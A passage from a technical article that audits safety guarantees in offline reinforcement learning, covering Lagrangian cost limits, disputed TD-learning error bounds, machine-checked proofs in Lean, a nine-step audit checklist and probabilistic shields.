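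Suppose the limit is 1, policy A has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and policy B has a reward of 1 and a cost of 2. Then L is λ for A and 1 − λ for B, so the first player picks B when λ is below 0.5 and A when it is above. Let λ start at 0.45 and change each round by 0.1 times the excess cost. The first player picks B, λ rises to 0.55, the first player picks A, λ falls back to 0.45, and the cycle repeats forever. The even mixture of A and B has a cost of exactly 1 and a reward of 0.5, the highest of any mixture within the limit. But each round produces only A or B, so the last policy could be B, which has a cost of twice the limit, depending on when training stops.

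Even the mixture can exceed the cost limit at an individual hospital. Le and colleagues define running the mixture as drawing one policy at random and following it. If each of many hospitals draws once and keeps the result, half of them will permanently exceed the limit. A hospital's average cost approaches 1 only if it draws again for every patient.

### What the theorem on the average shows

Theorem 1 of Chemingui and colleagues concerns π̄, the even mixture of the policies from all T rounds, and λ̄, the average price. It states that for every policy π and every permitted price λ,

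L(π, λ̄) − ε ≤ L(π̄, λ̄) ≤ L(π̄, λ) + ε, with ε = ε_RL + R_T/T.

Here ε_RL is the error of the offline-learning subroutine, meaning how far its policy falls short of the best one for the modified reward. R_T is the regret, the total amount by which the sequence of prices did worse than the best fixed price. The proof of the left-hand inequality has four steps:

1. L is linear in the price, so L(π, λ̄) is the average of L(π, λ_t) over the rounds.
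2. In each round, π_t is nearly the best policy for λ_t, so L(π, λ_t) is at most L(π_t, λ_t) + ε_RL.
3. By the definition of regret, the average of L(π_t, λ_t) is at most the average of L(π_t, λ̄) plus R_T/T.
4. The average of L(π_t, λ̄) equals L(π̄, λ̄), because the value of a mixture is the average of its members' values.

The right-hand inequality follows from the same facts. None of the steps limits the cost of an individual π_t. In the example, B is an exact best response to a Lagrange multiplier of 0.45, so the subroutine makes no error when it returns B, which has a cost of 2.

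The theorem doesn't bound the mixture's cost either, but we can derive a bound. Let λ_max be the largest multiplier allowed, and let λ* be the multiplier at which the constrained optimum is a best response (0.5 in the example). If λ_max > λ*, the two inequalities imply that the mixture's cost exceeds the limit by at most 2ε/(λ_max − λ*).

If λ_max is too low, the mixture itself can be unsafe. With λ_max = 0.4, B is the best response for every permitted λ, so the theorem holds with ε = 0 and the mixture has a cost of 2. Chemingui and colleagues write that restricting λ to any bounded range gives an equivalent problem, but this example and their experiments both contradict that claim. When they lowered λ_max from 5 to 2, the average cost exceeded the limit on five of eight tasks and was 7 to 13 times the limit on three of those.

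The proof is also weak in how it treats the subroutine's error, ε_RL. The paper defines ε_RL as an average over possible datasets, so the theorem has no failure probability δ. The definition also treats the reward as given, but from the second round on, the modified reward depends on λ_t, which the program computed from the same log. A valid proof needs a bound that holds for all permitted values of λ at once.

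### The programs behind the theorems

In its experiments, O3SRL deploys the last policy. Chemingui and colleagues disclose this and explain that storing the policy from every round would take too much memory. The program also takes only ten gradient steps per round instead of training each policy to convergence, so the run produces neither π̄ nor the near-optimal π_t of the proof.

O3SRL does not separately estimate the policy's cost. It chooses among five fixed penalty weights on cost with EXP3, an algorithm for repeated choices with partial feedback, and the paper presents this as a way to avoid off-policy evaluation. However, its second theorem, which covers this variant, assumes a subroutine that returns an unbiased estimate of the learned policy's value. Producing that estimate from a log is itself off-policy evaluation.

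The second theorem is also weak at the published settings. Its error includes the term 1/(1−γ) divided by the number of prices, which is 20 for γ = 0.99 and five prices. With λ_max = 5, the theorem's bound on how far the cost can exceed its limit of 5 is then at least 2 × 20/5 = 8.

Le and colleagues do deploy the mixture. They estimate each policy's cost by fitted Q evaluation, which works like CQL's critic but without the penalty and with costs in place of rewards. Their theorem assumes coverage and completeness. They tested the method on Frozen Lake, an 8 × 8 grid with holes, using 5,000 recorded runs and a limit of 0.1 on the probability of falling into a hole. The mixture met the limit in every test. In a car-racing simulator with limits on braking and on distance from the lane centre, the mixture broke the braking limit in early rounds but met both limits at the end.

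The printed theorem does not explain this success. It allows the mixture to exceed the limit by

2(V̄ + ω)/λ_max, where V̄ = J_max + λ_max C_max,

plus estimation error. J_max and C_max are the largest possible values of the objective and the cost, and ω is the tolerance at which training stops. Since V̄ contains λ_max C_max, the excess is always at least 2C_max, which is more than any policy can cost. The bound is therefore vacuous for every dataset and every setting. A lemma in the appendix has J_max in place of V̄, and the proof weakens it for no apparent reason. For Frozen Lake, where λ_max was 30 and both maxima are 1, the printed excess is 2.07, while the lemma gives 0.067 (leaving out ω).

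A higher λ_max tightens the lemma but increases the number of samples needed for estimation, which grows with V̄⁴. At the Frozen Lake settings and an accuracy of 0.1, the formula gives a requirement of more than 470 billion transitions.

The last step of the proof also has a gap. It shows that the cost estimate is probably accurate for one policy drawn from the mixture, but a bound on the average cost needs the estimates for all T policies to be accurate at once. A union bound over the rounds would add only ln T to the logarithm, but it would not account for the program learning these policies from the same log it uses to estimate their costs.

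(The printed update rule for λ has the wrong sign, so it lowers the price when a policy breaks the limit. The experiments would hardly have converged that way, so the code presumably has the correct sign. A variant in the appendix averages the policies' weight vectors and returns the one policy that is greedy for the average. That policy need not have the average cost, and in the example it would again be A or B.)

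### Measured violations

Most recent methods are tested on the benchmark from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). It contains over 75,000 recorded trajectories from 38 simulated tasks in robot control and driving, and reports cost as a multiple of the limit. Chemingui and colleagues compared nine methods on eight of its robot tasks, with a strict limit of 5. Each result averages three training runs, with 20 test episodes per run.

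| Method | Approach | Tasks over the limit | Highest average cost (multiple of the limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR-Lag | Lagrange multiplier added to an offline learner | 7 of 8 | 30.2 |
| COptiDICE | corrects the distribution of visited states and actions | 7 of 8 | 17.4 |
| BC-Safe | imitates only recorded runs within the limit | 7 of 8 | 4.7 |
| CDT | sequence model conditioned on reward and cost | 6 of 8 | 6.6 |
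| CCAC | policy conditioned on the cost limit | 4 of 8 | 24.6 |
| CPQ | treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe | 3 of 8 | 2.4 |
| CAPS | switches between trained policies | 2 of 8 | 5.7 |
| FISOR | aims at no violations at all | 2 of 8 | 2.5 |
| O3SRL | Lagrange multiplier chosen by EXP3 | 0 of 8 | 0.7 |

The eight older methods broke the cost limit in 38 of 64 cases. O3SRL did much better, although this comparison comes from its own paper. On seven further tasks with a limit of 10, O3SRL exceeded the limit on one, by 31%. FISOR exceeded it on three, and on two of those its costs were 15 and 18 times the limit.

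Averages over training runs can hide unsafe policies. O3SRL's highest average cost in the table comes from a drone task, where the mean over three runs was 0.68 times the limit and the standard deviation was 1.18. Three non-negative numbers can have this mean and standard deviation only if two are almost zero and the third is about 2.04. One of the three trained policies had a cost of about twice the limit, although the task counts as safe. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) averages over three cost limits as well as three training runs, so a method with costs of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.1 times the limits would average 0.93 and count as safe.

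O3SRL's results also depend on its settings. With evenly spaced Lagrange multipliers, the average cost on the same drone task was 1.95 times the limit. With 100 gradient steps per round instead of ten, the average costs on two drone tasks reached 3.7 and 4.9 times the limit. The paper measured these costs in a simulator. A user with only a log would need to test the final policy's cost separately on held-out data, as in high-confidence off-policy evaluation.

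The benchmark also adds up costs without discounting, whereas the theorems bound discounted cost. A cost of 0.05 per step for 200 steps adds up to 10, but only to 4.3 when discounted at γ = 0.99.

### Keeping or replacing the mixture

The simplest way to keep the theorem's guarantee is to store all the policies and draw one at random. This may be practical for a few hundred small policies, but O3SRL updates its policy thousands of times. Choosing a policy at random may also be hard to justify to patients or regulators.

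Le and colleagues suggest picking the single policy with the best estimates. In the example, that means picking A, so the user gives up the entire reward of 0.5. Picking this way also favours policies whose costs the program happened to underestimate, so the chosen policy needs a fresh test too. In the car-racing experiment this would have mattered little, because the individual policies almost always met the limits.

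Regularisation can make the last policy converge. Suppose the first player in the example may randomise and receives a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy of its choice, which is largest for an even split. At λ = 0.45 it picks B with probability 0.73, for an expected cost of 1.46. λ then rises to 0.496, and the probability falls to 0.52, then to 0.50 in the third round. The last policy is now the even split, with an expected cost of 1. A theorem proving such convergence would justify deploying the last policy, but neither paper proves one for its algorithm. The learner in O3SRL's main experiments also produces deterministic policies, which cannot represent an even split.

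A different form of regularisation fixes λ in advance and trains once. Le and colleagues prove that each constrained problem has a matching value of λ. In the example this value is 0.5, but it makes A, B and every mixture equally good, so the learner may still return B. The matching value is also hard to find. In a grid search on the car-racing task, only about 10% of the regularised policies met both limits. Chemingui and colleagues tried five fixed values on a drone task, and the cost fell from 2.5 times the limit at the third value to zero at the fourth. The fourth value gave a reward of 0.47, almost the same as O3SRL's 0.49, but they needed the simulator to identify it.

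### Three meanings of a cost limit

The theorems of Le and Chemingui and their colleagues limit expected cost, so a policy that costs 100 in one run out of 100 and nothing in the others meets a limit of 1. Liu and colleagues define their benchmark the same way, yet also write that the agent "must not violate any safety constraints", which is a much stronger requirement. (The word "safe" has other uses as well. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count how many individuals do worse under a treatment than they would have done under an alternative.)

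A limit on each trajectory requires the total cost of every run to stay at or below c. A bound on expected cost does not imply this. By Markov's inequality, an expected cost of 1 guarantees only that at most one run in ten costs 10 or more. If the cost is instead defined as 1 when a run exceeds its limit and 0 otherwise, with the total so far included in the state, the expected cost is the probability of a violation. Frozen Lake uses this kind of cost, and a limit of 0.1 there allows one run in ten to end in a hole. Neither theorem shows that every run stays within the limit.

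The strictest meaning is that the policy never enters an unsafe state. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) writes this as h(s) ≤ 0, where h measures the violation in state s. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires C(π) = 0. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. The three meanings are therefore the same when c = 0.

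The Lagrangian theorems do not cover a limit of zero, because they assume that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, and costs cannot be negative. Le and colleagues suggest raising the limit slightly when the assumption fails, but then the policy may sometimes enter an unsafe state. Data alone cannot show that the violation rate is zero. Even if the new policy itself completes 1,000 independent runs without a violation, its true violation rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) considers logs that contain no unsafe examples, so the learner also receives a description of the constraint. Any guarantee of zero violations then depends on whether that description is correct and whether the learned model accurately predicts what happens in states missing from the logs.

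## Temporal-difference learning: a disputed bound and proofs checked by machine

Le and colleagues could enforce a cost limit only as well as they could estimate each policy's cost from the log. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, one of the oldest methods for making such estimates, works out the value of a fixed policy from one recorded transition at a time. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that the estimates converge, but their result does not bound the error after a given number of steps. A theorem published in 2015 was meant to bound that error, but its proof was faulty, and a later corrected theorem covers an easier case. Errors like this are one reason some researchers now write proofs in a form that a computer can check.

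### One transition at a time

When there are many states, TD learning describes each state s by a short list of numbers, its feature vector φ(s), and estimates the state's value as the weighted sum θᵀφ(s). After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, it updates the weights:

θ ← θ + α_n ( r + γθᵀφ(s′) − θᵀφ(s) ) φ(s).

Here α_n is the step size of the nth update. The expression in brackets is the temporal difference, the gap between the old estimate for s and a newer one computed from the reward and the estimate for s′.

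In the machine example from the first section, suppose the policy is "always slow" and the single feature is 1 while the machine works and 0 when it is broken, so the weight θ is the estimated value of a working machine. A step without a breakdown changes θ by α_n(0.8 − 0.1θ), and a breakdown changes it by α_n(0.8 − θ). With a 5% breakdown rate, the average change is α_n(0.8 − 0.145θ), which is zero at the true value of 5.52.

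The step size has to shrink so that the noise averages out, but not too fast. Each update multiplies the average error by 1 − 0.145α_n. The average error takes about 3.9 million updates to fall to a tenth of its initial size with α_n = 1/n, but about 40 with α_n = 10/(10+n). The right choice depends on 0.145, which is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95. This value depends on the breakdown rate, which the user doesn't know.

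Korda and Prashanth (2014), in *On TD(0) with function approximation*, describe the same difficulty in general. The error shrinks at the best possible rate, in proportion to 1/√n, only if the step size exceeds a threshold that depends on the share of time the process spends in each state. They also point out that the samples come from a single trajectory, so each state depends on the one before, the weights depend on all the states so far, and the early states are not typical of the long run. A proof has to bound how quickly the influence of the starting state fades.

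They claimed that their theorem, presented at a conference in 2015, overcame the second problem. With a suitable step size, the weights after n steps of one trajectory would lie within a constant times 1/√n of their limit, with probability at least 1−δ. A second theorem covered the average of the weights over time, which removed the need to know the threshold and gave a rate arbitrarily close to 1/√n.

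### The steps that failed

In *Finite Time Bounds for Temporal Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (2017), Narayanan and Szepesvári examined the full proofs of this paper and of a related one by Prashanth, Korda and Munos, whose algorithm draws transitions at random from a stored log. They concluded that the results, "if true, would need completely new proofs".

One step in Korda and Prashanth's proof mishandles the dependence between samples. It bounds the average of AᵀεA by C² times the average of ε, where ε is the error that arises because the process has not yet settled into its long-run behaviour, and A is a matrix of size at most C. This bound can fail when A is random and depends on the same trajectory as ε. In one dimension, suppose ε is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and A is 1 when ε is +1 and 0 otherwise. The average of A²ε is then 0.5, while the claimed upper limit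 is zero. Narayanan and Szepesvári report that one of the original authors confirmed the step was not justified.

Both proofs of the high-probability bounds contain algebra errors in computing aᵀa, the square of the update matrix a = φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ. A reader can find the mistake in the related paper by substituting numbers. With a single feature that is 0.5 in the current state and 1 in the next, and γ = 0.9, the correct square is 0.5² × (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.04. The printed formula gives −1.54, but a square can't be negative.

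Korda and Prashanth's high-probability bounds also rely on the unstated assumption that the algorithm projects the weights back into a bounded region after every update. Narayanan and Szepesvári object that this projection invalidates other steps in the algebra. The region must also contain the solution, whose location is unknown.

None of this shows that the theorems are false, and Narayanan and Szepesvári do not claim it does. They expect similar results to need considerably stronger assumptions. A related reason for caution is that, according to *Finite Sample Analyses for TD(0) with Function Approximation* (2017), the known rates applied only to modified versions of TD learning, such as those with a projection or with step sizes that depend on unknown quantities.

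### What the corrected theorem covers

Prashanth, Korda and Munos rewrote their paper in response. The preprint dates from 2013, and the January 2020 version, *Concentration bounds for temporal difference learning with linear function approximation*, states that it corrects the errors with substantially different proofs. A journal version followed in 2021.

Their algorithm repeatedly picks a transition at random from a fixed log and applies the TD update. Given the log, these picks are independent, so the proof no longer has to handle a process that has not yet reached its long-run distribution. The weights approach the least-squares solution, where the average update over the log is zero. For the machine's 95 slow decisions with five breakdowns, this solution is 5.43. By the theorem, the weights after n updates are within K/√(n+c) of the least-squares solution with probability at least 1−δ,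 where c is a step-size setting and K is nearly constant for large n.

Unlike the δ in a safety guarantee, this δ covers only the program's random picks, because the theorem treats the log as fixed. It does not cover the difference between 5.43 and the true value of 5.52. Another theorem adds a term for the error in the log itself, if the log is a single trajectory of the policy being evaluated. With one constant feature, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 recorded steps, that term is about 1.6, on a scale where no value exceeds 10. This theorem bounds an average over the recorded states and does not cover other states.

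The corrected theorem also has explicit conditions that the earlier version lacked or handled wrongly:

- The program must project the weights into a region known to contain the solution. Without the projection, Prashanth and colleagues prove a bound only on the average error.
- The step size depends on μ, the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the average update matrix. Users can compute μ from the log, but forming the matrix takes about as much work as the direct solution that the algorithm is meant to avoid.
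- μ must be positive. The earlier proof tried to derive a condition of this kind from the features alone, and Narayanan and Szepesvári showed that the derivation fails. It is now an assumption.

The last condition matters most for offline learning. It is easy to meet if the log comes from the policy being evaluated, but a hospital wants to evaluate a new policy using records of the old one. Suppose such a log consists mostly of transitions from a state with feature 0.5 to a state with feature 1, with no reward. Each update on one of these transitions multiplies θ by 1 + 0.2α_n, so the estimate grows even though the true value is zero. The projection would stop the growth at the edge of the region, but the estimate would still be wrong.

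The constants are large as well. For the machine's log, with δ = 0.05 and a well-chosen step size, the formula requires about 1.8 million updates before it guarantees an error below 1, while the direct solution takes one division. The 2020 proof also mistakenly squares a product that the preceding lines leave unsquared, and correcting this raises the requirement to about 2.9 million. Here too, averaging the weights removes μ from the step size but not from the bound. With step sizes of n^(−0.75), up to a small shift, the printed bound for the machine contains a factor of about 10¹¹⁷. Making the steps a tenth as large reduces this factor to about 500 million.

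Prashanth and colleagues leave the original problem, a bound for updates along a single trajectory, outside the scope of their paper. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari et al., 2018) covers that case, but Prashanth and colleagues note that its bounds concern the average error and have no failure probability δ.

### A lemma without the number of states

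A similar problem affected a prominent result in online learning, where the program learns by acting. Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, claimed that over a long enough run of T steps their algorithm loses at most about D√(SAT) in reward compared with the best policy, ignoring logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and D measures how long it takes to get from one state to another. This improved on the best earlier bound by a factor of √S. According to Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, the 2017 paper contains a lemma that bounds the L1 error of an estimated distribution by √(2 ln(1/δ)/n), regardless of the number of states. They write that the lemma "may not be correct" and show that, for equally likely states and large n, the error grows in proportion to √S. With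 50 such states and δ = 0.05, the error should exceed 2.4/√n in at most 5% of samples under the lemma, but the average error is 5.6/√n. Weissman's inequality gives a bound of 8.7/√n, which is consistent with that average. A bound can omit S only if it is for a value function fixed in advance. The journal version, Agrawal and Jia (2023), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a bound of about DS√(AT), which no longer has the claimed improvement.

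### Proofs that a computer checks

Reviewers missed these errors, although each involves only a line or two of mathematics. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists others: a peer-reviewed 2012 paper whose erratum withdrew a major result, a published "pseudoproof" that later researchers had to replace, and a standard textbook whose second edition fixed a major gap in the first.

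A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. The user writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the stated assumptions or results it has already checked. Coq, Isabelle and Lean are the best-known examples.

The early projects in reinforcement learning dealt with known environments, where the transition probabilities are given. CertRL, by Vajjha and others (2021), used Coq to verify value iteration and policy iteration, two standard methods for finding the best policy. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified similar solvers in Isabelle, which can also generate an executable program from the verified definitions. This closes the gap between theorem and code, at least for the generated part. But as Zhang points out, these algorithms involve no random samples, so their proofs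 contain none of the statistical reasoning that went wrong in the cases above.

Zhang used Lean to prove that Q-learning and linear TD learning converge to the correct limit with probability 1 when the data come from a single trajectory. The proof assumes that the process is aperiodic and has finitely many states, each reachable from every other. For TD learning, the features must be linearly independent. The step sizes are 1/(t+2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1.

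The project took three months of part-time work, and Zhang had no previous experience with Lean. The hardest part was proving that the expected value of a function of the state k steps ahead is the sum of the function's values, weighted by the k-step transition probabilities. Most papers would use this formula without comment, but proving it took about 1,000 lines of code, a tenth of the project. The difficulty was connecting Lean's abstract definition of conditional expectation with the simple formula for a finite process.

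Zhang's theorems concern the limit of infinitely many steps and do not bound the error at any finite time. Zhang expects concentration bounds to be straightforward once Hoeffding's lemma, the main step towards Hoeffding's inequality, has been formalised. None of the projects the paper describes has formalised a concentration bound for a reinforcement-learning algorithm or an offline safety theorem such as SPIBB's, although its reference list extends into 2026. The closest is FoML, a Lean project on how well functions learned from a sample perform on new data. Its developers designed their proof to avoid conditional expectations.

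### What a proof assistant catches and misses

A proof assistant would have stopped the faulty use of Hoeffding's inequality in Soft-SPIBB, because the user would have had to prove that the estimated action value is an average of independent numbers. It would also have rejected Korda and Prashanth's bound on AᵀεA and the square that comes out negative. It would have exposed the gap in SPIBB's proof by requiring a further argument before a count taken from the log could replace a fixed n.

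But it would accept Soft-SPIBB's second theorem if the rest of the proof were sound, because it would take the assumption about error growth as given, however rarely that assumption holds. Requiring a proof that at least one example satisfies the assumption would not help much. A process with one state and one action that always returns to that state satisfies it, because the error is the same at every step. MOPO's theorem would pass too, because its assumption that the error estimate is never too small would also be taken as given.

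A correct proof does not make a theorem useful either. Suppose Q-learning replays the machine's log of 100 decisions at random, with suitable step sizes. Its estimates converge to the best values in the estimated model, including the value of 10 for always running fast. A verified proof of this convergence would be correct, but a user who trusted it would always run the machine fast, which loses a third of its value.

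The formal statement also needs careful reading. Zhang warns that "IsMarkovKernel", a property in Lean's mathematical library Mathlib, has nothing to do with the Markov property of a process. It means only that the transition probabilities are proper probabilities. In Zhang's theorem for TD learning, each update uses the average reward in the current state under the policy, whereas a program working from a log uses the recorded reward, which may be noisy. This is a common simplification, and Zhang states it, but someone who read only that "linear TD has been verified" would not know about it.

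### Help from language models

Language models have made formal proofs easier to write. Zhang used Gemini and ChatGPT to learn Lean, search Mathlib for existing results and prove some small lemmas, but found that the models often made things up. In November 2025, Zhang judged that they could not yet reliably translate a theorem from ordinary language into a formal statement. Newer models may be better at this. A wrong translation is worse than a failed proof, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

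Zhang also discusses Gauss, an AI agent that completed a formal proof of the strong prime number theorem, a result about how many primes there are up to a given number. Gauss started from intermediate results that people had already formalised. It followed an 83-page plan that people wrote and revised several times in response to its failures. Some entries in the plan were as basic as the fact that a positive number equals its absolute value.

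A language model can also read an ordinary proof and point out doubtful steps, which takes far less work than formalising the proof but can produce many false alarms. Suppose a proof has 60 steps, one of them wrong, and a model flags 80% of wrong steps and 5% of correct ones. It will raise about three false alarms on average, so only about one flag in five will point to the real error. If only one proof in ten contains an error, about one flag in 38 will point to a real one.

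A person can settle many of these alarms by asking for a numerical counterexample. The bound on AᵀεA fails with two equally likely values of ε, and the formula for the square fails with a single feature. Anyone can check such an example in a few minutes, whether a person or a machine found it. If no counterexample turns up, the step may still be wrong, so someone has to write out the missing argument.

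## How to audit a safety claim

The seven cases broke at different points between the theorem and the policy in use.

| Case | Claim | What failed | How people found it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-SPIBB | The new policy loses at most a stated amount against the baseline | The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to something that is not an average, and a second theorem needs an assumption that hardly ever holds | Scholl and colleagues reread the proofs and built a two-successor example | Average the observed returns and add a constraint |
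| SPIBB | The loss is at most ζ | The theorem needs about two million samples per action, and experiments used 5 to 100 | Putting the settings into the formula | More data or a tighter inequality |
| Off-policy tests | An unsafe policy passes with probability at most δ | Users replace exact bounds with approximate ones and test more than once | A reader checked the bound for repeated tests, and a no-treatment policy outscored doctors | Exact bounds, fresh test data, δ divided among the tests |
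| CQL | Learned values underestimate the true value | Programs ignore the formula for the penalty weight, and the proof for linear functions has a false step | Comparing default settings with the formula, and an example with one weight | A larger weight in small tables, nothing yet for deep networks |
| MOPO | The policy maximises a lower bound on its true value | Nobody can check the error estimate, and short rollouts leave some values uncorrected | Researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator | Several critics or longer rollouts, which repair the training but not the guarantee |
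| Cost limits | A mixture of all trained policies nearly meets the limit | Some programs deploy only the last policy | Comparing the theorem with the experiments, and an example with two policies | Deploy the mixture, or test the last policy on fresh data |
| TD learning | The error after n steps is at most a constant times 1/√n | The proof mishandles dependent samples and contains algebra errors | Narayanan and Szepesvári checked the full proofs | A new proof for an easier case |

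These failures need different responses. A false proof step leaves a claim unsupported, even if the claim is true, and only a new proof or a weaker theorem can fix that. Soft-SPIBB's first theorem, the 2015 bound for TD learning and CQL's extension to linear functions all had this problem. MOPO's theorem is correct, but it assumes an error estimate that is never too small, and the user lacks evidence that this holds in their environment. SPIBB's bound is vacuous at the thresholds people choose, but more data would fix that. More data would not help with the cost limits, because the guarantee is for a different policy from the one deployed.

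In most of these cases, the algorithm did well on its benchmarks. Someone found the flaw by rereading the proof, putting numbers into a formula, or working through a small example by hand. The original paper had often disclosed part of the problem in a remark or an appendix, but its abstract claimed more.

### Nine steps

The steps below start with the theorem and end with the program. The early steps need only the paper and a calculator, and a clear failure in one of them can make the later steps unnecessary.

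1. Restate the theorem as one sentence with every quantifier. Which policy does it cover, in which environments, from which starting states, and what is random? The claim fails if the abstract or the conclusion asserts more than this sentence, for example the safety of a whole policy when the theorem is about single actions.

2. List the assumptions, including those that appear only in the proof, and try to break each one in an environment with one or two states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) is a good model, because it includes a small deterministic environment on which its own algorithm can fail even with infinite data. The example depends on a tie between two actions, so the reader learns that a unique best action would exclude it. An assumption is a problem if it is false in ordinary cases, or if a user could never tell whether it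 holds.

3. For each inequality, name the random variable, its range and the reason why the samples are independent. Then substitute numbers. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, add a useful check for estimated probabilities: the interval must reach its stated confidence for every true probability. Several textbook intervals do so only on average, or not at all for small samples. The step fails if the quantity is not the average that the inequality requires, if its range is larger than stated, or if the number of samples depends on their outcomes and the proof ignores this.

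4. Count the events in the union bound. Their failure probabilities must add up to no more than δ, and the data must not determine which events are on the list. Overcounting is harmless but wasteful. As Meggendorfer and colleagues point out, an action with one possible successor needs no estimate, and an action with two needs only one.

5. Recompute the constants at the settings of the experiments, and write the largest possible value next to the result. If a theorem allows a loss of 4,350 on a task where no policy can lose more than 30, it is vacuous there, however good the proof.

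6. Find the line of code that secures each property the proof uses. If the proof needs the best policy in a set, the program has to find it or bound how far it falls short. A missing line, a different formula or a default setting outside the theorem's range all count as failures.

7. Trace the data. Who collected them, with which policy, and when did they stop? Which part trained the policy, which part chose the settings and which part tested the result? Any use that the proof does not allow for is a failure, including a second attempt on the same test set.

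8. Try limiting cases: no data, unlimited data, a new policy equal to the baseline, δ = 1, a limit of zero. Unlimited data are especially useful because they remove all sampling error, so any remaining violation is a fault in the logic.

9. Simulate the whole procedure in environments where the truth is known, and count how often the guarantee fails.

### How many simulated runs

Suppose a policy violates its constraint in a fraction q of runs. The probability that n independent runs contain no violation is (1−q)ⁿ. For q = 0.05 this is 0.051 after 58 runs and 0.0485 after 59, so it takes 59 runs without a violation to support a failure rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence. For a rate of at most 1% it takes 299. If one run contains a violation, the 5% claim requires 93 runs in total. These numbers apply only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance, since anyone who keeps testing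 until the results support the claim faces the stopping problem again.

The failure probability δ is defined over logs, so each run of an audit requires a new log, a new round of training and a precise measurement of the resulting policy. A thousand episodes with one trained policy provide a lot of information about that policy, but they count as only one observation for estimating δ.

Simulation is good at refuting safety claims, but it cannot prove them. If a theorem has δ = 0.05 and 8 of 59 logs produce a policy below the bound, that is strong evidence against the claim, because eight or more failures would have a probability of less than 1% if the claim were true. Successful runs are not proof, because a theorem covers every environment that meets its assumptions and the runs cover only the simulated ones. If one environment in 10,000 breaks the bound, 299 randomly drawn environments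 will all miss it with a probability of 97%. The runs also provide no evidence about environments that the generator cannot produce.

A loose bound can also pass a test even if its proof contains an error. This probably could have happened in the Wet Chicken experiment on the repaired Soft-SPIBB. To check for this, an auditor can divide the error margin by ten and repeat the test. If the bound still passes with the smaller margin, the test could not have detected a mistake of that size.

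### A current example: a shield built from a log

A shield is a filter that lets a program choose only actions the filter classes as safe enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version that uses probabilities computed from a model of the environment. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds such a shield from a log and combines it with SPIBB. There is good reason to combine them, because SPIBB guarantees only performance about as good as the baseline's, and the baseline may be dangerous.

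The user supplies a list of unsafe states, a list of target states and the graph of the environment, meaning every transition that can occur. The program then puts an interval around the estimated probability of each transition. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin η on either side, using N(s,a) samples and δ divided by the number of transitions. For every action, the program computes the probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities inside the intervals and the best possible decisions after the action. If the result is above 1−θ, the action is "θ-safe" and the shield admits it. SPIBB then runs as before, except that blocked actions get probability zero and the baseline's probability for them is spread evenly over the admitted ones.

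Theorem 1 of the paper states that, with probability at least 1−δ, the actions the shield admits are θ-safe in the true environment. Lemma 3 extends this to the learned policy, and the abstract includes the phrase "guaranteeing, with high probability, a safe policy".

#### Restating the theorem

The restated theorem is weaker than the claim in the abstract. It guarantees that after an admitted action, some way of continuing reaches the target safely with probability at least 1−θ, but not that the learned policy will continue that way.

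The machine from the first section shows the difference. Suppose the operator has a third action, switching the machine off for good, and that "switched off" is the target and "broken" is the unsafe state. With θ = 0.2, running slowly is θ-safe, because the machine breaks with a probability of 5% and the operator could switch it off right afterwards. A policy that always runs the machine slowly therefore takes only θ-safe actions, but the machine will eventually break with probability 1. And the program would choose this policy if the log contained, say, a thousand slow steps and a dozen switch-offs, because running slowly earns 0.8 per step and switching off earns nothing.

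This does not make Theorem 1 false, because Galesloot and colleagues define a θ-safe policy as one that takes only θ-safe actions. They also state that the shield ignores past risk to keep the computation tractable. But a reader who takes "safe policy" to mean one that violates the specification with probability at most θ will be wrong, so the claim in the abstract fails the first step.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) already raised this objection. It says that the 2020 version of the shield by Jansen and colleagues gives no formal guarantee for the policy and may violate safety in practice. Its replacement gives the policy a budget, which starts as the total probability of violation that the user allows. Each action must assign a budget to every possible next state, and the average of these, weighted by probability,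 must not exceed the current budget. An unsafe state uses a budget of 1. For the machine with a budget of 0.2, the first slow step leaves (0.2 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.158 if the machine survives. The next three leave 0.114, 0.067 and 0.018. A fifth slow step would need 0.05, so the operator has to switch off after four, apart from a small chance of one more step. The risk of the four steps is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%.

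That version required known transition probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) extend it to probability intervals learned from samples. They prove that every policy the shield permits meets the limit, provided the intervals contain the true probabilities. With few samples, however, they sometimes could not construct a shield. Their experiments also provide weaker evidence than their proof. They estimated the share of safe runs from 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three training runs, and 15 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 18%.

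#### Breaking the assumptions

Theorem 1 assumes that every state has at least one θ-safe action. (The unsafe states are presumably exempt.) When a state has none, the program picks the action closest to the threshold and also allows all actions within κ of it. The theorem does not apply to a policy that passes through such states.

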